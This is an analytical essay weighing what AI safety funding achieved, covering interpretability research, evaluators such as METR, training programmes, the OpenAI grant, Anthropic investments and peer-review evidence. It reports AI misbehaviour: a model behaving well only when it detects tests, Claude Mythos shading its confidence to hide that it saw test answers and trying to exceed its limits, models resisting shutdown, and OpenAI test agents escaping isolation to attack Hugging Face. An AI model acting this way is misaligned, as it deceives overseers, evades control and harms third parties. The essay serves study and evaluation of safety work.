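The team found a case from Anthropic most instructive. Before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the activity pattern associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The true rate may not be 8%, because the intervention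 only partly removed the model's awareness of tests and might have had side effects. But from the tests alone, the problem would have seemed to be gone.

DeepMind's team concluded that autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. The team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal, without claiming that everyone else should. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the new approach as choosing important safety problems and testing every method on models that exist today. Months earlier, Nanda had told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. He had once seen a low chance of an enormous benefit, and now saw a high chance of a medium one.

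### Doubts on record

After DeepMind's announcement, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021. In May 2025, months before the announcement, he and a co-author attacked the whole project in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers.

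His scepticism was consistent, but it is hard to score as a forecast. Leaving a subject off a list doesn't predict what will go wrong with it or when, and by May 2025 many of the disappointing results were already in. A better record of doubt is *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published in August 2023, when excitement about autoencoders was growing. It described an audience member who asked after a talk on interpretability what the point of it was. The speaker realised that several popular methods produced attractive pictures that hardly anyone in industry seemed to use. The post admitted that this was a feeling rather than an argument, and that most of the research was not yet meant to be useful.

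The most accurate and modest advice from that year appeared in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, where researchers debated whether the field should do more work with immediate uses. One argued that such work would make the field healthier because people could evaluate the results in simple ways. DeepMind's team adopted a very similar rule two years later, after much expensive work on a measure the team could not interpret.

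Other researchers discovered the problems by doing the work. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) described six months of work on autoencoders that ended in disappointment. He had looked for the mechanism by which a small Google model refuses requests and found almost nothing of interest. Yet he felt awkward about leaving, because new companies were turning the research into products and longtime critics were withdrawing their objections. A poll of informed opinion in December 2024 might have suggested that the sceptics were losing the argument.

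### Was it bad for the field?

In 2026 Shlegeris judged that mechanistic interpretability had been "probably pretty bad" for AI safety because of its opportunity cost. He had led interpretability research himself, so he knows the field well, but he also runs Redwood, which could have employed some of the same people.

His judgement depends on what those people would otherwise have done. Suppose interpretability attracted 100 researchers who each produced one unit of value a year, and that other safety work would have produced two. If 60 of them would have done that other work and 40 would have left safety altogether, the field lost 120 units to gain 100. If the proportions were reversed, it lost 80 to gain 100. Nobody has good figures for the relative value of the work or for the proportions. Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research,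 partly because people are drawn to the romance of understanding an alien mind and partly because interpretability has better teaching materials and needs less computing power to start. Those attractions could also bring in people who would never have worked on safety.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a Stanford academic, suggests that even someone who would rather wait to invest in the subject should hope that somebody else is working on it. This is a good argument for having a few groups work on an unlikely idea, but not for having hundreds do so.

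Defenders also say the training was not wasted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that people who learned to manipulate a network's internals and to test explanations of its behaviour can use those skills on other safety problems. In the Sonnet audit, for example, interpretability researchers fixed a test that had stopped working, and they did not need a deep understanding of the model to do it. One researcher with experience of the field was less sure how well the skills transfer, and warned that its members tend to look for interpretability-based solutions whatever the problem. When Nanda's colleague investigated why some models resisted being shut down, he found the answer by reading the reasoning the models had written out and varying the instructions, which took scientific care but none of the field's special tools.

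Sparse autoencoders have also had successes. In a contest at Anthropic, researchers gave a model a secret objective and asked teams to find it. Nanda told Wiblin that the teams that could use autoencoders won. This is close to what safety researchers originally hoped for, although the organisers knew there was an objective to find, and a company checking a new model would not.

Anthropic has continued to use these tools on its newest models. According to Astral Codex Ten, when its researchers audited Claude Mythos Preview, they trained an AI system to translate the model's internal activity into English. After Mythos came across the answers to a test by accident, the translation showed it deciding to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious. In another experiment from the audit, an autoencoder identified activity associated with security risks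 and unsafe code when Mythos tried to break out of its permitted limits. The researchers misjudged what these concepts did. When they suppressed the activity, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using the concepts to hold itself back.

### A verdict that keeps changing

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a paper in Transformer Circuits, the company's outlet for interpretability research, on the representations that a model can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how slightly changing each part of the network's activity would affect its tendency to produce a given word, such as "France", later on. Averaging these measurements over about a thousand prompts removes the influence of any one context and leaves a direction that stands for the word.

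Astral Codex Ten describes several experiments with these directions. If someone asks the model which currency people use in the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, "France" becomes active even though it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "China", the model answered as if the tower were in China. When they inserted an unrelated concept and asked the model what it was thinking about, it named that concept. These are strong results because the researchers changed something inside the network and correctly predicted the change in behaviour. But the experiments cover only what the model can report, and a dangerous plan might not be stored in a form it can report.

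Then, in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misunderstood neurons from the beginning. Cammarata had helped to popularise the theory of superposition and now thought it mostly wrong. A famous neuron in an image-recognition network, which seemed to respond to both cats and cars, turned out on his reading to detect V-shapes. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. (A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and the estimate treats the two directions separately.)

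Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* considered the possibility that interpretability was much closer to a solution than anyone had thought, but warned that Cammarata might be wrong. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, reported that some people at OpenAI called the claim historic, while specialists in the field tended to think it was fine. He thought the work was solid but that some people had overstated it, and that it did not mean interpretability would soon be solved.

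Hyperdimensional illustrates the idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. But an ingenious reader can find a common theme in many random lists, which is a good reason to wait before relying on the 90% figure. That figure will mean more if other people can use Cammarata's descriptions to predict what makes each neuron respond to new text. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer.

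If he is right, much of the mixing of concepts by superposition, which sparse autoencoders were meant to undo, may not have existed. The critics of autoencoders would then have been right about the method, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that networks are too messy to understand. Since 2023 informed opinion has gone from excitement to disappointment and partway back, so a funder who asked whether the money had been wasted would have received different answers in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

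### What a funder could have known

Doubt alone would have been a poor guide for funders. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom held that nobody could understand what went on inside neural networks. A funder who deferred to that view would have paid for none of the research that taught people to work with a model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic used that skill to show that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was false. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling the story this way, and the technique that worked was much simpler than the ambitious ones. Even so, work that most experts had thought hopeless led to something a safety team needed. The reviewers who advised Capecchi to drop his gene-targeting project made the same kind of mistake.

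The doubts about MIRI were more useful than the general scepticism about interpretability because they were specific. Qualified people had read particular papers and named a condition (powerful AI from deep learning within 20 years) under which the work would probably not help. A funder could respond with a smaller grant, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016. It could also watch whether the condition was coming true, and deep learning had made a great deal of progress by the time the larger grants ran out.

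A funder of interpretability in 2023 could not have known whether autoencoders would work, but could have known that nobody had agreed on what would count as working. Linear probes already existed, and comparing them with autoencoders on a practical task would have taken months rather than years. Researchers also had reason to be wary of elegant results. In one admired experiment, a team appeared to rewrite a model's knowledge so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later researchers found that the new fact was overriding the old one rather than replacing it. If someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the altered model might answer Rome. Nanda says it took two more papers to correct the errors in one of his own.

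Demanding practical tests carries some risk for a funder. DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector might score perfectly on a test by catching only models that openly state their intention to lie. One critic of the team's new approach feared that the field was settling for modest improvements and no longer trying to solve alignment, which is close to Wentworth's complaint about easy problems. The risk is smaller if the funder uses the test to compare methods and not to decide which problems to fund. Researchers could have compared an autoencoder with a probe in 2023 and still kept trying to understand a whole network, but the comparison could have shown them a year or more earlier that the autoencoder was not getting them there.

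## What the money changed, for good and for ill

A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so people who argue about AI safety grants mostly rely on testimony from those who gave the money, received it or worked alongside them.

Even honest grantees can credit the wrong funder. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, a reader relayed an account of a project that received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund while it was negotiating with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then agreed to cover the project's lower budget minus that $200,000. If it would otherwise have covered that whole budget, the first grant gave the project no extra money and in effect paid for something else Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, so it would be a mistake to judge the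 Survival and Flourishing Fund by the project's results. Nanda described a similar deduction from one of his own grants and thought it reasonable, since he could not have used more money.

### Evaluators that AI companies do not pay

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is one of the clearest successes for safety donors. It takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, although the companies let it use their models for free. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) said the money would pay for tests of how well AI systems can act on their own. Other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Longview and the British government's AISI. METR does not list Coefficient Giving among them, which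 fits the Lightcone director's belief that METR mostly avoided Coefficient's money because of personal ties. METR's success is therefore better evidence about safety philanthropy in general than about Coefficient, the field's largest funder.

METR is best known for measuring AI agents' "time horizons", meaning how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an agent can complete without help. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR's *Why donate?* calls the research central to forecasts of when AI will transform the world. That is plausible, but a better forecast reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. METR may have had a more direct effect through its earlier work on a scheme in which companies would strengthen their safeguards as tests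 showed their models becoming more capable. It says many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate, and attacked Hugging Face over several days. Hundreds of agents eventually joined in. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published theirs the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Stan credits Coefficient's grant to Redwood with paying for that investigation.

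OpenAI would presumably have investigated the attack anyway, and it could have hired a commercial security firm to check its work. But few such firms would have had people experienced in studying how AI agents reason and cooperate, and nobody could have trained a team in the six weeks between the attack and the reports. Donors had paid for that expertise years before anyone needed it. OpenAI's choice of METR and Redwood is some evidence that no obvious substitute existed, and it is better evidence than a statement from OpenAI would be, because OpenAI had to act on its opinion. But OpenAI might have made the same choice simply because it preferred investigators it already knew.

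Companies also have commercial reasons to find out what their models can do, and governments have begun to test models themselves. Philanthropy most likely added a group that could publish unwelcome findings, and do so earlier. METR calls independent funding crucial, but it does so on a page that asks for donations. Comparing the outside reports on Hugging Face with OpenAI's own, and counting the important findings that OpenAI left out, would provide stronger evidence.

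The next donation to METR will probably change less than the early ones did. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months, and that Amodei has proposed it for a central role in the outside supervision of AI companies. METR's chief executive says it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

### Where the trainees went

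MATS has surveyed its former participants several times. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, either in a job or independently. Only 72 people replied, 46% of those who had taken part in the first four programmes, so the survey found about 56 people still in the field out of roughly 157. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed.

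One later group had weaker results. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 61% of the scholars who had stayed on for extra research were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing, and 22% were doing some related work. But 17% had not found a job by December 2024, and only 6% had joined technical safety organisations. Most had hoped to work at a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to do so and succeeded.

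In a larger survey in late 2025, the share of respondents who said they worked for AI safety organisations ranged from 50% to 80% or more, depending on the group. MATS treats such figures as an upper bound, because people whose careers have gone well are more likely to answer. It also concluded that alumni credited professional connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills. This matters for estimating what would have happened without the programme, because a better CV may decide which of two applicants gets a job without adding anyone to the field. Connections could do more if they help a newcomer find a collaborator or start an organisation.

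Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, is the most striking example. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that a respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, later said almost the same in an advertisement for MATS. He is a former participant and now a mentor, so he has reason to be generous, but as a founder he is also better placed than anyone to know how he met his colleagues and what he would otherwise have done. One organisation like Apollo might justify several years of training, even if most participants would have had much the same careers without it.

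Some trainees may end up making AI more powerful. A forum user who went through the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, estimated that about 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies in roles outside the safety teams. He made the estimate quickly and advised readers to treat it as a rough guide. Thirty people could matter a good deal if they were unusually able, although some would have joined those companies without a fellowship.

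MATS could learn much more about its effect on careers by using records it already has. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, mentors ranked the finalists, and around 120 people received offers. Researchers could follow the last few people each mentor accepted and the first few on the waiting list who never got a place. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a large difference in their careers three years later would mostly be due to the programme.

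### Work that reached governments

In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy claimed some credit for that year's political attention to AI, though it described its role as "sometimes modest". One of its grantees, the Center for AI Safety, had organised a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Other grantees had contributed to Britain's AI Safety Summit and to an American executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

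Another possible explanation is that governments were responding to ChatGPT, which had appeared a few months earlier, and would have done so without philanthropists. One sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum went further, arguing that films such as *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before any safety group did, so the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings anyway. The films probably made the idea familiar, but they could not help officials decide which models to test or how to test them.

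A defender of the field's record replied that effective altruism had led to more AI safety institutes, and to better people in them, partly because some of its members accepted lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere. This claim is reasonable, since governments needed specialists to staff the institutes and philanthropists had paid to train many of them. But neither side gave names or numbers. Counting the staff who had come through funded programmes would be a start, and the officials who hired them could say whom they would have chosen instead.

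The sceptic's example was Australia, where an advocacy group called Good Ancestors had probably contributed in some way to the government's plans for an institute. In its statements, the government mostly stressed deepfake pornography and threats to jobs, so the sceptic suspected that it might have acted anyway. In Britain, the effect of philanthropy may be larger than it looks. AISI now funds METR and runs its own alignment grants, so if earlier philanthropy did help to staff it, some of today's public money for safety research is partly a result of that philanthropy.

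### The missing breakthrough

The same sceptic replied to a former journalist, now at Coefficient Giving, who had written that he himself had been wrong to dismiss AI risk in 2015. The journalist cited people he had met at a conference that year, including Olah and Shlegeris, who later did influential work. The sceptic admitted he knew little about the research and accepted that these people had been right about how fast AI would improve. But he could not name a breakthrough in alignment from either MIRI, which had existed for 25 years, or Redwood, which had existed for five. He thought any company that wanted to sell a reliable product would have done much of Redwood's work itself.

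A defender answered that Redwood had pioneered AI control, its work on models that might act against their users. He suspected that a close look would show Redwood was largely responsible for this work, but he cited no study showing this. He added that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is fair, though it means the field's supporters have to argue from intermediate results such as papers, tests and trained people.

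A breakthrough would be easier to recognise if people agreed on what one would look like. One possibility is a reliable way to find hidden goals in a model that somebody else trained. To test such a method, outsiders could take 20 models, plant a secret goal in some of them, and ask auditors to identify which ones. The auditors would have to succeed even when the models were trying to hide their goals, and raise few false alarms. In Anthropic's contest, the only team that failed to find the planted goal was the one that could only send questions to the model, as an outside auditor might.

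Another possibility is a training method that keeps a model honest on tasks too difficult for people to check, with an explanation of why it should work on models more capable than the ones tested. Nobody has either of these, so the sceptic is right that the central problem is unsolved. His claim that companies would have done the same work is less convincing. A company loses customers if its model makes obvious mistakes, but it has a weaker commercial reason to check whether the model is behaving well only until it has a chance to do something terrible.

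Sometimes the same work helps both safety and sales. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Christiano and other safety researchers helped to develop this technique. It made language models much better at following instructions, which made them much easier to sell. The defender who praised Redwood cited it as an example of safety work that may have done harm by speeding up AI development.

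### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

People who think safety philanthropy did harm usually begin with OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected much more benefit from this partnership than from what OpenAI did with the money. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal.

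Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that studied risk but did not build advanced systems. It wanted a close relationship with a company that built them, and its technical advisers considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. A seat on OpenAI's board would let Karnofsky encourage alignment research and planning for future policy problems, and he intended to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn how the field worked, meet its best researchers, and make safety a more respectable subject for them to study.

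Open Philanthropy expected the size of its grant to OpenAI to surprise readers, since it was eight times what it gave MIRI over three years starting in the same year. It defended the grant as a hits-based bet and said that OpenAI had enough other money not to depend on it. It also listed three questions to answer later, including whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", and planned a thorough review before any renewal.

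Open Philanthropy fully disclosed unusually close personal ties in the announcement. Dario Amodei and Christiano, two of its technical advisers, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers still had no way to tell how much the decision was affected by having OpenAI employees among the advisers who could help judge OpenAI.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, criticised the deal almost at once. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money was not important to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. That approval could help it recruit people who shared the worry.

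His argument is awkward for the grant's defenders, because they usually say that the money made little difference. One of them, after rereading messages from the time and speaking with Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought it would most likely have raised money from investors somewhat earlier and set up its profit-making company sooner, or received more from its first donors, who had in theory promised up to $1 billion. He recalled that Altman had been relaxed about the offer and would have been content if Open Philanthropy had declined. If so, the grant probably did little to speed up OpenAI's research, but it is then more likely that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement.

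A critic in the same discussion thought the money was harder to dismiss, because frontier research depends partly on luck. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. If OpenAI could spend $100 million from other sources, an extra $30 million would raise its chance of at least one such result from 63% to 73%. If it had $300 million from other sources, the chance would rise only from 95% to 96%. The harm therefore depends on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere. The defender, who had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, replied that investors had kept funding that laboratory because of a good story and smaller achievements, without any single spectacular result. The model also leaves out timing, and extra money might bring forward a success that would have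 come anyway.

### What the board seat achieved

When a forum user asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its influence, the defender said that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the agenda and pressed the other leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure how much more he could legally share, and said it is hard to show what any one board member changed. Another user remembered a grantmaker saying that the seat had led to good changes she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. This is second-hand testimony about secret events, so it should not persuade anyone who already doubted the grant. It also leaves the public without a proper answer to Open Philanthropy's own question about concrete differences.

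Karnofsky later discussed the grant with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that OpenAI had helped speed up AI and create hype, and that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI as a whole, since much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in early decisions. He did not regard the grant as one of Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

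In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of its computing power for alignment over the next four years. One forum user thought this alone made the grant worthwhile. Another pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had at the time. If its total grew about 4.2-fold a year, as training runs had been growing, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of its 2027 total. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work in May 2024. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that the board seat had led to the promise.

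In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Some forum users traced this to the influence that the 2017 grant had bought. One of them still considered the grant a good bet but worried that Altman might return and remove the directors who cared most about safety. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. A board seat gives a director a vote and access to information, but the vote had much less power once the company's staff and investors sided with Altman.

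The largest effects may have come through the people who worked at OpenAI. One supporter of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI thought it was quite likely the funder's best, because influence over OpenAI had cost so little. He also guessed that people from effective altruism who worked there had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, far more than the money could have. He did not hold the grant responsible for most of them being there, and he thought their work was probably good on balance because of the influence and safety research that came with it.

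He told a critic that the grant would be an excellent trade if it sped up the race by 0.001% and made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, although he thought the real speed-up was much larger. The critic guessed that even a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus did good, but admitted that a decent argument could change his mind. Their judgments depended on the size of these two effects, which neither of them could measure. The 2017 forecast that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important was correct, and it was a good reason to want influence there, but the evidence that Open Philanthropy got enough influence to justify the grant is weak.

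### The investments in Anthropic

In 2021 several OpenAI researchers, including the Amodeis, founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, and Moskovitz also invested. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) reports that the round valued the company at $623 million. A year later Bankman-Fried put in about $500 million through FTX for non-voting shares. Unlike a donor, an investor can get the money back and give it away later, but can do the same harm by helping a company grow.

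Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India. That is more than Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and field-building in all of 2025. He and Tuna had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle early that year so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Tuna also wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The transfer removes most of the worry about personal profit, but some conflict remains because the money available for their future grants still depends partly on Anthropic's success.

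The personal ties have also continued. One critic reported that Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to invest. Transformer notes that Karnofsky is now married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic.

The critic put the case against the investments to Tallinn. He thought people who feared a race should have agreed not to help another company join it. Investing also signals approval and can make it socially harder to criticise the company afterwards. Tallinn conceded that this had worried him. He had talked it over with Yudkowsky and a colleague before going ahead, and knew of someone who had declined to invest for that reason.

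But he did not think refusing would have slowed Anthropic. Its well-known founders could easily have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price. He believed they had chosen investors like him to keep the profit motive from shaping their early strategy. He described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. This would give him more to spend if AI advanced quickly, which is when he expected safety work to need the money most.

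Tallinn's account is plausible, and the critic largely accepted that other investors had been available by then. But as an investor he has an interest in believing it, and he acknowledged that the names of safety-minded backers might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. If venture capitalists would have supplied the same money, he and Moskovitz did not make Anthropic possible and cannot claim its safety research as a result of their investment. They can still claim that returns which would have gone to other investors will go to charity, and perhaps that the founders had more freedom in the early years.

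The founders' own pledges are much larger. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values them at $112 billion. One forum user thought it at least plausible that effective altruism's early interest in AI had led several of the founders to start the company. If so, the movement deserves some credit for the money but also bears some responsibility for adding another competitor to the race.

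### Did warnings about AI speed up the race?

A few million dollars spent on persuading people that AI would soon be immensely powerful might have sped up its development more than any payment to a company. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent superhuman AI gave free publicity to the companies building it. Investors heard that the technology would change the world, and officials concluded that the country could not do without it. He thinks this may help explain why the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, put so much pressure on Anthropic when it refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Hegseth then signed a contract with OpenAI.

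Marcus wants more work on AI safety and agrees that society should prepare. He objects to exaggeration, which he blames for enriching companies that had not earned it and for drawing attention away from present harms such as fraud and misinformation. That part of his case depends on the forecasts having been badly wrong, which was easier to believe before hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. But his main charge does not depend on the forecasts being false, because even accurate warnings can speed up a race.

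The evidence for it is thin. Marcus suggests a plausible motive for Hegseth, qualified with a "perhaps", but cites no document or witness to show that safety groups' warnings affected the decision. Companies had strong reasons to advertise their products as world-changing, and hundreds of millions of people could try those products themselves. A historian could look for better evidence in investors' memos and officials' letters from before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field were making such claims and safety groups would have had more influence.

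Other people date the damage to those earlier years. One forum user suggested that safety advocates had interested future company leaders in advanced AI, helped DeepMind's founders meet, and encouraged the creation of OpenAI. He considered this a stronger criticism than the complaint that safety research had achieved nothing, but said he had not investigated the history. Much of what he described would also predate the large grants, and philanthropists who began paying for research in 2015 can't be responsible for introductions made five years earlier.

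Safety funders paid for some of the later warnings, including the 2023 statement on extinction. These warnings may also have helped build support for restraint, such as Amodei's September 2026 call for stricter controls and permanent access for outside auditors. If Open Philanthropy's grantees deserve credit for making the public and governments take powerful AI seriously, they also deserve some of the blame for any government that responded by trying to get it first.

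## Would wider review have chosen better research?

Critics of insularity imply that reviewers from outside the small circle that chose the grants would choose better. Medical research is the best place to check this, because its funders have relied on panels of outside scientists for decades and researchers have studied what the panels chose.

### Can panels predict good research?

At the NIH, scientists in the relevant field score each application, and the agency turns the scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best. It then funds applications mostly in that order until the money runs out.

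In 2015 two economists compared the percentile scores that review panels had given 137,215 projects, funded between 1980 and 2008, with what the projects later produced. They compared applications judged by the same panel in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, degrees and university. Among applicants with similar records, a score about ten points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers in the most cited 1%. So the panels had noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

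*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the same data and reached a much less favorable conclusion. It included only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If someone picked one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the percentiles would put them in the right order about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 334 led to no citations.

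Both results can be true because citations vary enormously between grants. Scores can be nearly useless for choosing between two proposals, yet selecting by score can still raise the average over thousands. Fang and colleagues report that a difference of ten percentile points corresponded to about 96 citations, while the average grant in the full sample had 291. They suspected that timing explained some of this, because papers now attract more citations than they used to and recent winners needed better scores. But the economists had compared grants from the same year and still found a difference. A safety funder making 50 grants could expect a similar modest advantage from a good panel, though chance would usually make it hard to detect.

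The two analyses largely agree about the best scores, which matter most to anyone hoping for a few great successes. Fang and colleagues found that grants with a percentile of 2 or better had clearly more citations than the rest. The economists found that an improvement in percentile from 10 to nearly 0 was associated with 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1%, as many such papers as the average grant produced. This is evidence against the common complaint that panels can't recognise exceptional work.

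The economists also found that projects with percentiles worse than 50 did better than their scores predicted, which favours individual grantmakers. NIH officials had almost certainly funded these projects as exceptions. They were unusual and made up only about 1% of the total, but it seems that an official can sometimes be right to overrule a panel. Coefficient's grantmakers rely on that kind of discretion for nearly everything they fund.

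Neither analysis covered rejected applications, so we can't tell from them how many good projects the panels turned away.

### Who reads the proposal

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the NIH's procedure and had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality, and an application's result seemed to depend more on who read it than on the research it proposed. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but that the reviewers had no common way of turning a number of weaknesses into a score.

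Panels meet partly to resolve such differences. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement between reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. People who discuss a proposal come to agree with one another, but another group may reach a different conclusion. The same is probably true of AI safety grantmakers who have discussed the same ideas for years.

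A much larger study from Norway, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), had less bleak results. It analysed 134,991 reviews at four funders and measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances. The reviewers' combined scores had a reliability of between 0.50 and 0.65, below the usual standard of 0.75 for "good". Earlier studies had put the reliability of a single reviewer at between 0.17 and 0.37.

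A standard formula shows how much extra reviewers help. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k independent reviewers has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.3, two reviewers reach 0.46 and seven reach 0.75. If AI safety proposals are about as hard to judge as medical ones, the two people behind a typical Coefficient grant fall well short of 0.75, and probably below 0.46, since one of them starts from the other's recommendation.

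Reliable reviews can still be inaccurate, though, because seven reviewers who share a mistaken belief will agree with each other. Choosing reviewers more carefully would not help much with reliability either. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but found that specialists agreed slightly less. Only about 3% of the disagreement came from the stable habits of particular reviewers.

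Reviewers agree more easily on what to reject than on what to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time on whether weaker applications deserved money, but only 33% to 35% of the time on the best ones.

### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

Outsiders might catch errors that a close community misses, or they might reject anything strange. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment on this in a grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, without knowing who had written them.

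Reviewers gave lower scores to work close to their own, with a gap of about one point on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant reviewers. The researchers think experts were harsher because they noticed more of the faults. If alignment is similar, adding reviewers from other subjects would raise scores on average. This counts against the criticism that insiders are lenient towards their own kind of research. But the reviewers did not know whose work they were reading, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have favoured a friend.

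Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of keywords in it that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth scored worse. The researchers could not rule out that these proposals were less promising. They also found signs that the experts' ranking was more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group, particularly among the best proposals.

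A funder that averages reviewers' scores can miss novel work, because new ideas seldom get high marks from everyone, as Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments*. Suppose five reviewers all give a safe proposal 7 out of 10, while two give a strange one 10 and the other three give it 4. The safe proposal wins, with an average of 7 against 6.4. If each reviewer controlled a fifth of the money, the strange proposal would have two willing backers. Whether this would fund better research depends on how often the enthusiastic reviewers are right.

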